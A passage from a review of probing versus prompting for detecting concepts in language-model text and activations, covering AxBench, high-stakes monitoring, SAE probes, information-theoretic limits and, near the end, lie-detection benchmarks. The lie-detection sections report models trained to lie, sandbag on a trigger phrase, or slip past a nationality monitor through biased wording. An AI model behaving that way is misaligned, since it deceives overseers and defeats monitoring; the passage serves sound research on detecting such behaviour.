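| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
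| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature picked using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.914 | not tested |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Language models wrote the descriptions and the positive texts in AxBench, yet prompting a language model to detect concepts in those texts ranked fourth, behind three methods that use activations. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference among those three, and they describe prompting as not far behind. Prompting's rank is evidence against the idea that text-based labels alone make it the best detection method.

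In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the positive examples and judged whether a concept was present in a text. The two Gemma models, whose activations the probes used, were never asked to make that judgment, so AxBench doesn't show whether a probe beats asking the subject model. A small Gemma model would probably judge less accurately than GPT-4o-mini, in which case the probes would lead Gemma by more than they led GPT-4o-mini.

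The prompting score also depends on how GPT-4o-mini gave its answers. It rated each text 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, which produced many ties, and a tie counts as only half a pair. Suppose it rated every negative 0, and also rated a share m of the positives 0. Then

AUROC = (1 − m) + m/2 = 1 − m/2

An AUROC of 0.929 corresponds to m = 0.142, or about one missed positive in seven. Some of these misses could be texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote without expressing the concept. A probe gives finer scores, so it has few ties.

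As in the other comparisons, the probes had labeled examples to learn from and the prompted model did not. In AxBench, these examples contained clues unrelated to the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positives in the training data and Gemma wrote all the negatives, so a detector could learn to tell the two writers apart. It could also use the subject matter. For a concept about programming, the positives answer programming requests, while only 15% of the negatives do. Relying on the writer's style hurts a detector on the test set's hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote, but helps it on the ordinary negatives.

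These advantages could explain why prompting lost on texts that any competent reader can judge, but they don't show that it would have won a fairer comparison. Prompting scored only 0.013 below the difference of means, and on the list for layer 31 of the larger model it had the highest score, 0.943 against 0.942 for the probe.

A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, scored 0.914 on AxBench, within 0.015 of GPT-4o-mini and 0.028 of the best method. This suggests that the benchmark may not test a deep understanding of concepts. Either the texts contain words that give away their concepts, such as "rent" and "lease" in texts about rentals, or the language models that wrote them have recognizable vocabularies. Wu and colleagues say that the classifier exploits statistical biases in text from language models, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

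One could separate these explanations by having the same model write both the positives and the negatives, as Abdelwahab and colleagues did for ambition. Either way, word choice predicts the AxBench labels so well that activations can add little. Probes had much more room to improve on word choice with the harmful-request prompts in XSTest, described earlier, because a classifier based on single words reached only 0.679 there.

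Wu and colleagues also tried a more realistic mix of texts, since most real texts don't contain a given concept. They added 3,600 negatives per concept, which left about 1% of the texts positive. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, although LAT did considerably worse.

### Steering results in AxBench

The steering results were much clearer, and prompting did best. Here the prompted model was Gemma itself. Another language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to bring the concept into its answers, and Wu and colleagues placed it before the user's request. The steering methods had to produce the same effect by changing Gemma's activations.

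GPT-4o-mini then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three scales: how well it included the concept, how well it related to the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which falls sharply when any rating is low and is 0 when any rating is 0.

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

In one example, Gemma had to explain natural selection while expressing positive sentiments and describing enjoyable experiences. Prompting produced an answer that compared evolution to a sculptor patiently revealing beauty in the stone. Its ratings were 1, 2 and 2, with a harmonic mean of 1.5. Steering with an SAE feature produced an answer that called natural selection "a resounding success" and praised the huge number of participants. Its ratings were 1, 1 and 2, with a harmonic mean of 1.2.

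Prompting averaged 0.894 over all concepts, against 0.543 for ReFT-r1, the best of the representation methods. Three ways of finetuning Gemma on the positive examples averaged between 0.615 and 0.741. Prompting's advantage grew with the size of the model. At layer 20, prompting scored 0.731 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.509 on the smaller Gemma, compared with 1.075 and 0.630 on the larger one.

The test suits prompting rather well because the task is to work a named concept into an answer, and an instruction for that is easy to write. GPT-4o-mini performed the same task to create the positive examples, and it must also recognize the concept when scoring the result. If a vector changed Gemma's behavior in a consistent way that had no name, nobody could write the instruction, and the vector would get no credit for the change.

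### Results for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues' main probe used activations from Llama-3.3-70B and learned which tokens of a conversation to weigh most heavily. Its mean AUROC over the six test collections was 0.916, level with medium-sized language models and behind the largest prompted ones.

Unlike AxBench, the study lets us compare a probe on a model's activations with the same model answering a question about the text. For Llama-3.3-70B, the paper gives two averages for the prompted model, 0.929 and 0.970, both above the probe's 0.916. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.887, while the prompted model scored 0.877 in one part of the paper and 0.916 in another, so it's unclear which was better. The wording of the prompt also made a large difference, especially for small models, so McKenzie and colleagues tried four versions and picked one for each model.

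The averages hide large differences between collections. On Aya Redteaming, where the human annotators agreed least, the probe beat every language model except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that models differ in which texts they classify as high-stakes, since the two detectors that did well both drew on Llama-3.3-70B. If so, the probe benefited from sharing that model's standard. On the mental health posts, the probe lost to nearly all the language models. It often wrongly flagged very short posts without context, such as "What's the schedule?"

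The probe also missed many high-stakes cases in ToolACE, a collection of conversations in which a model uses software tools. Whether some of those cases are high-stakes depends on where the model is running. For example, McKenzie and colleagues consider a routine-sounding stock price lookup high-stakes when the model supplies live information for trading. A prompted model that saw the same conversation would also lack that context.

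The difference in cost is enormous, and it is easy to reconstruct. The probe multiplies the 8,192 numbers in each token's activation by two sets of weights. Counting a multiplication and the addition that goes with it as one operation, this takes

2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations per token

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a separate model with 8 billion parameters uses about 16 billion operations per token, roughly a million times as many. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the ratio is more than 8 million. The estimates for language models count multiplication and addition separately, so a like-for-like comparison would halve both ratios.

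The probe also worked as a first filter, as in the study by Kramár and colleagues. McKenzie and colleagues ran a finetuned Llama-3.1-8B only on the 40% of conversations where the probe was least certain, and the combination did as well as running the finetuned model on every conversation. They leave open whether some safety-critical states show up only in activations, which they couldn't have tested with labels assigned from the text.

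All these scores depend on the models available at the time. AxBench used a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may well be better readers. Kramár and colleagues (2026) found that probes for cyberattack requests roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which suggests that probes remained competitive with stronger readers, at least for that concept.

### Results for sparse autoencoders on 113 tasks

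Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether SAEs would help someone who already has good ways of training probes, a narrower question than in the other two studies. Their SAE probes used a small set of features, up to 128 in the main experiments, chosen because their average activity differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, trained on the ordinary activations of Gemma-2-9B.

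For each task, they trained every method on up to 1,024 examples and picked the one that did best on separate validation examples. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and measured how each chosen method did on new test examples. This imitates what a practitioner could do, and it avoids the common mistake of trying many SAE probes and reporting whichever does best on the test.

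SAE probes were selected in 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding them still slightly lowered the average test score, presumably because some scored better in validation than on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested conditions where they thought SAEs might have an advantage, such as very few training examples, rare positives and wrong labels. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of them.

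They also held up worse when the texts changed. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.64 on French translations of the texts. The feature's description mentioned living rooms but gave no indication that the feature would do worse in French. AxBench has the same weakness at its first stage, where a plausible phrase is used to describe a feature that behaves differently.

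None of the five alternatives was a prompted language model, so the study doesn't show whether either kind of probe would beat one. It also tests only concepts that already had labels, which leaves open whether SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody has thought to label.

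## The argument that text-based labels favor prompting

In the comparisons described so far, probes sometimes beat a prompted language model and sometimes lost to one. Language models had also supplied many of the labels in those comparisons, either by reading the texts or by writing them on request. Prompting may owe some of its success to this. The argument that it does has six steps:

1. Every label needs an annotator.
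2. The annotator sees only the text.
3. The concepts in a labeled dataset are therefore concepts that an annotator can judge from text.
4. A prompted detector resembles the annotator, since both read the text and both are often language models.
5. Prompting therefore does well on the concepts in the dataset.
6. The concepts on which activations would help most are under-represented in the dataset.

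If all six hold, these datasets make prompting look better relative to probes than it would if researchers could also test the concepts nobody can label. Prompting may still lose on such a dataset, as it narrowly did in AxBench, but the argument implies that it would have lost by more if those concepts had been included.

### Who assigns the labels and what they see

Some labels need no annotator. Kantamneni and colleagues took the professions of athletes from a sports database. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, used conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity, and labeled a conversation as persuasive if the second person decided to donate. Persuasion succeeded in most of the conversations, so they had GPT-4.1 generate more unsuccessful ones, which means some of their labels still depend on a language model.

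Labels from real outcomes don't necessarily give probes an advantage over prompting. Jaipersaud and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.2-3B's activations to predict whether persuasion had worked, and also asked the model directly. Both methods reached nearly the same best AUROC, at about the same point in the conversation. This is probably because people who refuse to donate usually say so, so the outcome is fairly easy to judge from the text. Concepts like ambition and envy have no database or donation record to consult, so someone has to label them by reading the text.

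An annotator may also know more than the detector. Suppose a researcher secretly instructs a model to pose as a dentist and then labels its replies as pretense. A detector that sees only the replies may have no way to tell that the model is pretending. Datasets like this are an exception to the second step, and they are valuable because the text alone may not determine the label. But most concept datasets don't work this way. In the ambition and high-stakes studies, GPT-4o labeled the same texts that the detectors saw.

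Studies sometimes include concepts that are hard to judge from text. Jaipersaud and colleagues also wanted to detect whether a persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well GPT-4's labels matched a person's. Kappa was only 0.33 for these strategies, compared with 0.80 for whether the persuasion had succeeded in a set of conversations between language models.

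They kept the strategies in the study but stopped scoring detectors against labels, and instead measured how close each detector's estimates came to those of a strong GPT-4 model. In effect, they tested for GPT-4's idea of a rhetorical strategy, which GPT-4 can by definition judge from the text. So when annotators disagree about a concept, researchers may replace it with one reader's version of it, which favors prompted language models.

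Researchers also have to know which concept they want before anyone can label it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper about what sparse autoencoders are good for, that detection benchmarks take the concept as an input, as when a researcher asks whether a text mentions dogs. In other research the concept is the answer, as when someone wants to know what makes people click on a headline. A detection benchmark can't reward a method for finding such a concept.

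### Annotators and subject models

Text-based labels favor prompting most when the prompted model is also the annotator. But researchers often want to know whether probing a model shows more than prompting it. If that model is much weaker than the annotator, as Llama-3-8B was in the earlier envy example, the labels may favor the probe.

McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, compared probing and prompting on two ranking tasks, using Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model gets a short story and has to find other stories that illustrate the same proverb. In the other, it gets a line from one of Augustine's Latin sermons and has to find lines with a parallel structure, as "strength might be weakened" parallels "satiety might thirst". They trained small classifiers on the models' activations as probes, and prompted the models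 to score 20 candidates from 0 to 10.

The table gives mean average precision, which is 1 if every true match ranks above every other candidate.

| Task | Classifier on Llama activations | Llama, prompted | GPT-5.2, prompted | Claude Opus 4.5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Sermon lines | 0.93 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

On the sermon lines, the classifier scored about five times as high as the prompted Llama models. Much of this gap may come from the distance between lines rather than from recognizing parallel structure. Parallel lines are usually close together, and ranking lines only by their distance within the sermon scored 0.98, higher than the classifier. Adding the activations to the distance didn't improve the score. McGovern and colleagues shuffled the candidates in the prompts so that the prompted models couldn't use distance, but the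 activations may have contained some information about it.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly matched the classifier without the distance clue, so a strong model can judge parallel lines from the text even though the Llama models can't report them. On the stories, the classifier on Llama's activations did no better than prompting Llama, and the two stronger models did far better than both.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a gap that is harder to explain by a shortcut. They asked three open models roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who made a product or wrote a book, and drew 1,000 answers per question from each model. A language model marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the recorded answer. For each question, they measured how often a method scored a right answer above a wrong one, which resembles an AUROC for that question alone.

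One group of scores used only the model's outputs, such as the probability of giving the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The other score came from a linear probe on the model's activations. The probe beat every output-based score in all three models, by a relative margin of 40% on average, with 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

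The probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions with marked answers, while the prompted model was given only the question, so some of the probe's margin may come from that training. Anyone who knew the facts could also have assigned the labels from the text. The study therefore shows that a model's reports can leave out information its activations contain, but not that a probe would beat a well-informed reader.

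*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) also reports that probes trained to pick the right option were consistently more accurate than the models' own answers. In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), a model assigned a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, but a probe on its activations gave the correct answer. The paper attributes many such mismatches to different routes to a prediction within the model, rather than to an intent to give an answer the model "knows" to be wrong.

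In the high-stakes study, prompting Llama-3.3-70B worked better than probing its activations, perhaps because a model of that size can apply GPT-4o's standard nearly as well as GPT-4o can. Labels from a strong annotator thus favor prompting when the prompted model is about as capable as the annotator, but they can make probing look better when the subject model is much weaker.

### Prompting can lose on concepts that any reader can judge

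A capable prompted model may still do badly on concepts in a text-labeled dataset. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compared monitors for harmful prompts using the F1 score, which is higher when a detector catches more positives and raises fewer false alarms. A linear probe with only 5,377 parameters scored 86.9 out of 100 and beat much larger prompted models, including GPT-4o-mini. The paper calls these experiments preliminary, but together with the AxBench results they show that prompting doesn't always win on concepts that can be judged from text.

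Supervised probes also benefit from text-based labels, because they learn the annotator's standard from their training examples, such as whether a question about picking locks counts as harmful. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes significantly with only 32 examples from their evaluation datasets. A prompted model could get some of the same benefit if its prompt also included labeled examples.

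Even with this objection, a weaker version of the fifth step holds: a prompted reader does better on concepts that readers can judge than on concepts they can't, whether or not it beats probes. The dataset then favors prompting only if probes' performance would drop less than the prompted reader's on the missing concepts.

### Activations contain no more information than the text

The sixth step assumes that activations help more with some concepts than with others. Information theory gives a reason to doubt that they ever add anything to the text. The mutual information between a label Y and a text X measures how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the label:

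I(Y;X) = Ent(Y) − Ent(Y|X)

Ent(Y) is the label's entropy, or the uncertainty about it in bits before anyone sees the text. Ent(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the text is known. If half the texts in a dataset express envy, Ent(Y) is 1 bit. If the text always determines whether envy is present, Ent(Y|X) is 0 and I(Y;X) is 1 bit.

A fixed model computes the same activations H every time it processes the same text. Someone who knows the text and the model could therefore work out the activations, and learning them would remove no further uncertainty about the label. Someone who knows only the activations may be left with more:

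Ent(Y|X) = Ent(Y|X,H) ≤ Ent(Y|H)

Subtracting each side from Ent(Y) gives

I(Y;H) ≤ I(Y;X)

This is the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data can lose information about a label but can't add any.

Suppose a dataset has four equally common texts, two with envy and two without, so the text carries 1 bit of information about the envy label. If the model produces identical activations for one text with envy and one without, those activations leave both labels equally likely. This happens for half the texts, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits and the activations carry only 0.5 bits about the label. If the model produces different activations for every text, they carry the full bit, which is the most they can carry.

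Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to probes for grammar in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They argued that BERT almost certainly gives every sentence different activations, so one could in principle recover the sentence from them. The activations then hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence. In their view, a perfect probe would teach researchers only about language, not about BERT.

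Peng and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why classifiers on SAE features didn't beat ordinary probes. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so it can lose information about a concept but can't add any.

The inequality also covers concepts like lying. If a fixed model's activations show that it is lying, then some function of the complete text shows it too, though it may be impossible to find or compute that function without running the model.

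### Why a probe can still beat a reader

The inequality compares how much information the text and the activations contain, but it doesn't account for how much a particular user can extract. Pimentel and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. In theory, BERT's activations hold at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText's numbers do, because one can work out the word from the activations. But in six of eleven languages, including Turkish and Finnish, their trained classifiers extracted slightly less from BERT, because they couldn't learn to extract all of the information from the available examples. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted.

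Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to measure this. Their definition starts with a family V of predictors that someone is able to use. One family might contain every linear probe on a model's activations, and another might contain every prompt one could give to a particular language model. Each predictor f looks at an input x and assigns probabilities to the possible labels. The remaining uncertainty is the average penalty of the best predictor in the family:

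Ent_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the correct label y. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the penalty grows as the probability falls. The usable information is the reduction in this penalty that comes from seeing the input:

I_V(X → Y) = Ent_V(Y|∅) − Ent_V(Y|X)

The symbol ∅ means that the predictor sees no input. Xu and colleagues require that each family let its predictors ignore the input, so access to the input can never make the best predictor worse.

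Suppose half the texts express envy, so the penalty without any input is 1 bit. The best available prompt gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on every text, and the best probe gives it 0.8.

| Detector | Average penalty | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | −log₂ 0.6 = 0.74 bits | 0.26 bits |
| Best probe | −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits | 0.68 bits |

The probe gets more than twice as much usable information as the prompt, although the text contains at least as much total information as the activations. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the original, though a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message makes that information usable without adding any in the classical sense.

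A language model may do something similar for a probe by turning a text into activations from which a simple classifier can read a concept. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes a similar point about features in general, noting that it is easier to learn from embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers, than from short strings of words. Processing can also make a concept harder to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a model may encode a concept in such a tangled form that a linear probe can recover little of it from activations that contain it.

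Better models can overcome the disadvantage that limited ability creates for prompting. GPT-5.2 found parallel lines far better than the small Llama models did, and future models will probably judge more concepts from text. As the prompted model improves, the information it can use gets closer to the total information in the text.

Not having the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed, is a different problem. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model to believe that a bridge opened in 1932 and another copy to believe that it opened in 1940. Both copies then process the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932." A reader who doesn't know which copy is running can't tell from this sentence whether the model believes it, however capable that reader is. The activations may show it, because they depend on both the text and the weights W. The inequality for this case is

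I(Y;H) ≤ I(Y;X,W)

The reader needs more than the sentence. They could use the weights to run the model and compute its activations, or study many examples of what this particular copy believes and learn to predict its beliefs.

A reader may also see only part of the text that the model processed. Companies often give a chatbot instructions that its users don't see, and those instructions affect the activations on every later reply. A probe may therefore detect something that a monitor can't learn from the replies alone. The inequality holds for the full text, including the instructions, but not for just the replies.

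In Oldfield and colleagues' random-vector test, even the full text and the weights wouldn't have helped a reader, because the text no longer determined the activations.

Text-based labels remove most of these advantages. If an annotator always gives the same text the same label, the label is a function of the text, and determining it doesn't require access to weights or hidden instructions. If researchers use the annotator as the prompted detector, its usable information about the label is close to the total. A probe has room to do better only when the prompted reader is weaker than the annotator or applies a different standard.

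### A hundred concepts, of which sixty get tested

An invented example shows how much the choice of concepts could matter. Suppose researchers would like to detect 100 concepts, and annotators can judge 60 of them from text. Prompting averages an AUROC of 0.93 on those 60 and 0.55, barely above chance, on the other 40. Probes average 0.90 on the 60 and 0.75 on the 40.

| Concepts | Prompting | Probes |
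|---|---|---|
| 60 judgeable from text | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 40 others | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| All 100 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The averages over all 100 concepts are

prompting: 0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.778

probes: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.840

Prompting leads probes by 0.03 on a benchmark built from the 60 judgeable concepts, but probes lead by about 0.06 over all 100. Someone who used the benchmark to choose a method for all 100 concepts would choose prompting, the worse method, even though all its scores may be accurate.

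The size of the error depends on the share of concepts the benchmark includes, s, and on prompting's lead over probes inside and outside the benchmark:

error = (1 − s) × (lead inside − lead outside)

Prompting leads by 0.03 inside and trails by 0.20 outside, so the error is 0.4 × (0.03 + 0.20) = 0.092, the difference between prompting's reported lead of 0.03 and its actual deficit of 0.062.

Ten missing concepts, rather than 40, would be enough to put probes ahead. Prompting's total lead on the 60 judgeable concepts is 60 × 0.03 = 1.8, and probes gain 0.20 on prompting with each missing concept, so nine would produce a tie. If only five were missing, the benchmark would overstate prompting's lead but still rank the methods correctly.

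The result also depends on the assumed score of 0.75 for probes on the missing concepts. If probes scored 0.55 there, the same as prompting, prompting would still lead by 0.018 over all 100 concepts. Probes would need to average about 0.595 on the missing concepts to match prompting overall. In practice, nobody can fill in the second row of the table from text-based labels, because the concepts in that row have none.

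The total of 100 is arbitrary because "mentions a bridge" and "mentions a stone bridge" could count as one concept or two. The share of concepts that are missing therefore depends on how they are counted. It makes more sense to weight concepts by how much it would matter to miss them. A single missing concept, such as a model's intention to deceive its developers, could then outweigh dozens of everyday ones.

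### How much the missing concepts matter

Access to activations may make a large difference for only a few concepts. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested a concept for which access should help: whether a model will answer a question correctly. They compared probes on that model's own activations with probes on the activations of a different model reading the same question. They trained both kinds of probe to predict whether the first model's answer matched the known correct answer.

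On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's. Any two of the study's three main models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on one model could predict the other's success from what both found easy or hard. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at the questions where the two models differed. On factual questions, probes on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for every model and factual dataset they tested. On mathematics problems, they still had no advantage.

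This result supports both sides. Averaging over all the questions hid an advantage of access, much as averaging over judgeable concepts might. But the advantage was small even on questions selected to reveal it, and it was absent in mathematics. The outside observer was also a probe trained on many examples of the first model's successes and failures. A prompted model given only the question would probably have done worse, so the study is better evidence about the value of access than about the value of probing over prompting.

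Probes may also fail on the missing concepts. A supervised probe needs labeled examples, so researchers can't train one for a concept that the test omits for lack of labels. Some methods need no labels, but in AxBench both LAT and the SAE features chosen by their descriptions did far worse than supervised probes. Some concepts may also be absent from a given model's activations, or present only in a form that no simple classifier can use. The invented 0.75 assumes that someone had other labels for training and that the model represented the concepts fairly simply.

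Another objection is that the concepts readers can judge from text may be the ones people need. A company that monitors its chatbot for cyberattack requests can have someone read a flagged conversation and decide whether the alarm was right. If no reader could tell, the company would have trouble checking the alarm or explaining why it had blocked the user. Readers may also become able to judge other concepts. Peng and colleagues note that once researchers have found and named a concept, they can label texts for it directly and no longer need the activations.

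This objection is convincing for monitoring what users ask. It is weaker for monitoring a model whose own text may be misleading, because someone reading a flagged reply has only that text as evidence. For that purpose, a few concepts missing from the labeled datasets could matter more than all the concepts that readers can judge from text, but only if probes can detect them.

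## Lie detection, where the text may not settle the label

Suppose a developer trains a model to say that the sky is green. Any reader can see that the sentence is false, but whether it is a lie depends on what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. The model could produce the same text in three cases. It is lying if it still believes the sky is blue, and sincere if training has changed its belief. It may also have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex, with no belief behind it.

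Lying is therefore a natural place to look for the cases that, by the previous section's argument, text-labeled datasets leave out. Researchers still need labels to test a lie detector, so they have to find evidence of the model's belief outside the sentence.

### When a misleading answer may not be a deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus mainly on strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. They describe three ways a label can go wrong.

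A misleading output may come from habit rather than an intent to deceive. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model learned to summarize loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the final decision. The training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit because the training task was so narrow, but the summaries alone don't show which it was. They suggest changing what the model has reason to believe about its audience and checking whether its behavior changes too. If the model keeps misleading an audience that it has good reason to think is no longer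 fooled, the behavior is probably a habit.

The model may also be playing a role. One instruction in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security incident from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a thriller, describing its own rigid posture before assuring the president that all the documents were safe. MASK would label the reply dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the instruction, but a novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such instructions resembled ones they would meet in real use, the larger and newer models rated most of them much less plausible than instructions written by real users. The question itself may have lowered some of those ratings.

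Finally, an instruction can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Someone who knew that Gemini normally gives its real name might label its claim to be Qwen a lie. But Gemini was very hard to talk out of this claim, whereas telling it to stop roleplaying almost always ended its MASK roles. Telling it "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same lasting effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original instruction probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make its answer honest. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a model keeping up a lie might also resist questioning.

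Each of these problems depends on how one attributes beliefs to a model. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behavior. An observer can usually guess what an animal wants and infer its beliefs from what it does. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, its beliefs change easily with context, and in conversation it takes few actions that could contradict its words. Several sets of beliefs may fit the same behavior equally well, so some statements may have no clear label, even for someone with unlimited access to the model.

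### Liars' Bench

Some researchers try to avoid part of the difficulty by detecting lies regardless of their purpose, since a lie requires a belief but no plan to mislead. Kretschmar and three colleagues took this approach in 2025 with Liars' Bench, a benchmark containing both lies that researchers prompted and lies they trained into open models.

In one setting, the model answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, such as how a virus might evade the immune system. If it answers correctly under several harmless phrasings but incorrectly when the question is framed as harmful, the benchmark labels the wrong answer a lie. In another, researchers trained models to assume that the user has a particular gender, tailor their advice to it, and deny knowing it when asked. In a third, models learned to do worse on yes-or-no reading questions when the prompt contained a phrase from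 a certain family. According to Cooney and colleagues, the benchmark counts a model as lying if it holds a belief that contradicts its statement in any context, even if nobody has shown that it holds that belief while making the statement.

In the gender setting, the transcript alone can't show whether the model is lying, because an ordinary model would give the same denial truthfully. Kretschmar and colleagues tested linear probes and a classifier that uses the model's answers to follow-up questions. In many of the settings, both had balanced accuracy near chance. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements not flagged, so a detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5.

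Poor scores could mean that the detectors failed or that some labels were wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answers marked as correct in the hazardous-knowledge setting. For samples from Llama-3.3-70B, the checking model disagreed with the marked answer in 34% of samples labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. If the marked answer is wrong, a model that gives a different answer may not be saying anything it believes is false. The checking model probably made mistakes too, so these figures are rough.

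Smith and colleagues found another problem in an earlier version of the same setting, which told the model to reply with only a letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so to disrupt the harmful project. It seems to have been trying to refuse within the required format, since a model trying to deceive the user would probably not have explained itself.

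### Labels from written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, labeling its denial a lie seems easy. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models, whose most sophisticated known deception still relies on written reasoning.

Smith and colleagues object that a model could deceive without writing the deception down, and researchers who rely entirely on the chain of thought would label that case honest. Those researchers couldn't tell whether a detector picks up deception in general or only written deception. Smith and colleagues expect this to matter more as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it out.

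Some researchers discard the doubtful cases, which has a different effect from labeling them honest. In an invented example, a model tells 100 lies, and its reasoning reveals 70 of them. A judge that reads the reasoning flags 63 of those 70 and 3 of the other 30. A probe flags 60% of each group, or 42 and 18 lies.

| Treatment of the 30 unwritten lies | Judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as lies | catches 66 of 100 | catches 60 of 100 |
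| Discarded | catches 63 of 70 (90%) | catches 42 of 70 (60%) |
| Labeled as honest | catches 63 of 70, with 3 false alarms | catches 42 of 70, with 18 false alarms |

Discarding the unwritten lies increases the judge's lead over the probe from 6 percentage points to 30. Labeling them as honest also counts 18 of the probe's correct detections as false alarms. This is the same bias that text-based labels produce for ambition or envy, except that the annotator now reads the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

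### Prompted lies in 31 models

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, compared four detectors that cover the main approaches:

| Detector | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | GPT-5.5 Pro reads the reasoning and the answer and grades its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a lie |
| Apollo probe | Activations while the model writes its answer |
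| Did-You-Lie (DYL) probe | Activations at the model's "yes" or "no" when asked whether it lied in its last message |
| Unrelated Questions | The probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 follow-up questions that have nothing to do with the statement |

The judge doesn't see the system prompt, the hidden instructions that may have told the model to lie. The other three detectors learn from examples, and Cooney and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a collection of ordinary chatbot answers.

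Cooney and colleagues built their first test from trivia questions that a model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which they took as evidence that it knew the answers. The model then answered each question twice, once with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once with one that encouraged lying, for instance by direct instruction, pressure or a role. The evaluation set had about 5,000 samples. Because some of the roles might have changed what the model believed, the researchers regard this set mainly as a way to compare detectors.

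The test covered 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy and the model's score on a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

The judge's scores depended heavily on whether the model being tested wrote out its reasoning. On Llama-3.3-70B and three Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, none of which writes out reasoning before answering, the judge's balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.60, while the Apollo probe scored between 0.74 and 0.84. On the other models, the judge mostly scored above 0.9. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, presumably knew that many of the trivia answers were wrong, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model being tested knew the right one. The judge's fixed threshold may also have contributed to its low scores, since it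 would not have flagged a suspected lie that it graded 7. Even so, these results are good evidence that activations can help when the visible text doesn't settle the label.

### Thirteen models trained to lie

A system prompt that tells a model to lie is an obvious clue to the model's motive, even if the detector can't see the prompt. Developers also want to detect lies that a model has learned in training. Researchers study these with model organisms, which they deliberately train to have a known hidden behavior.

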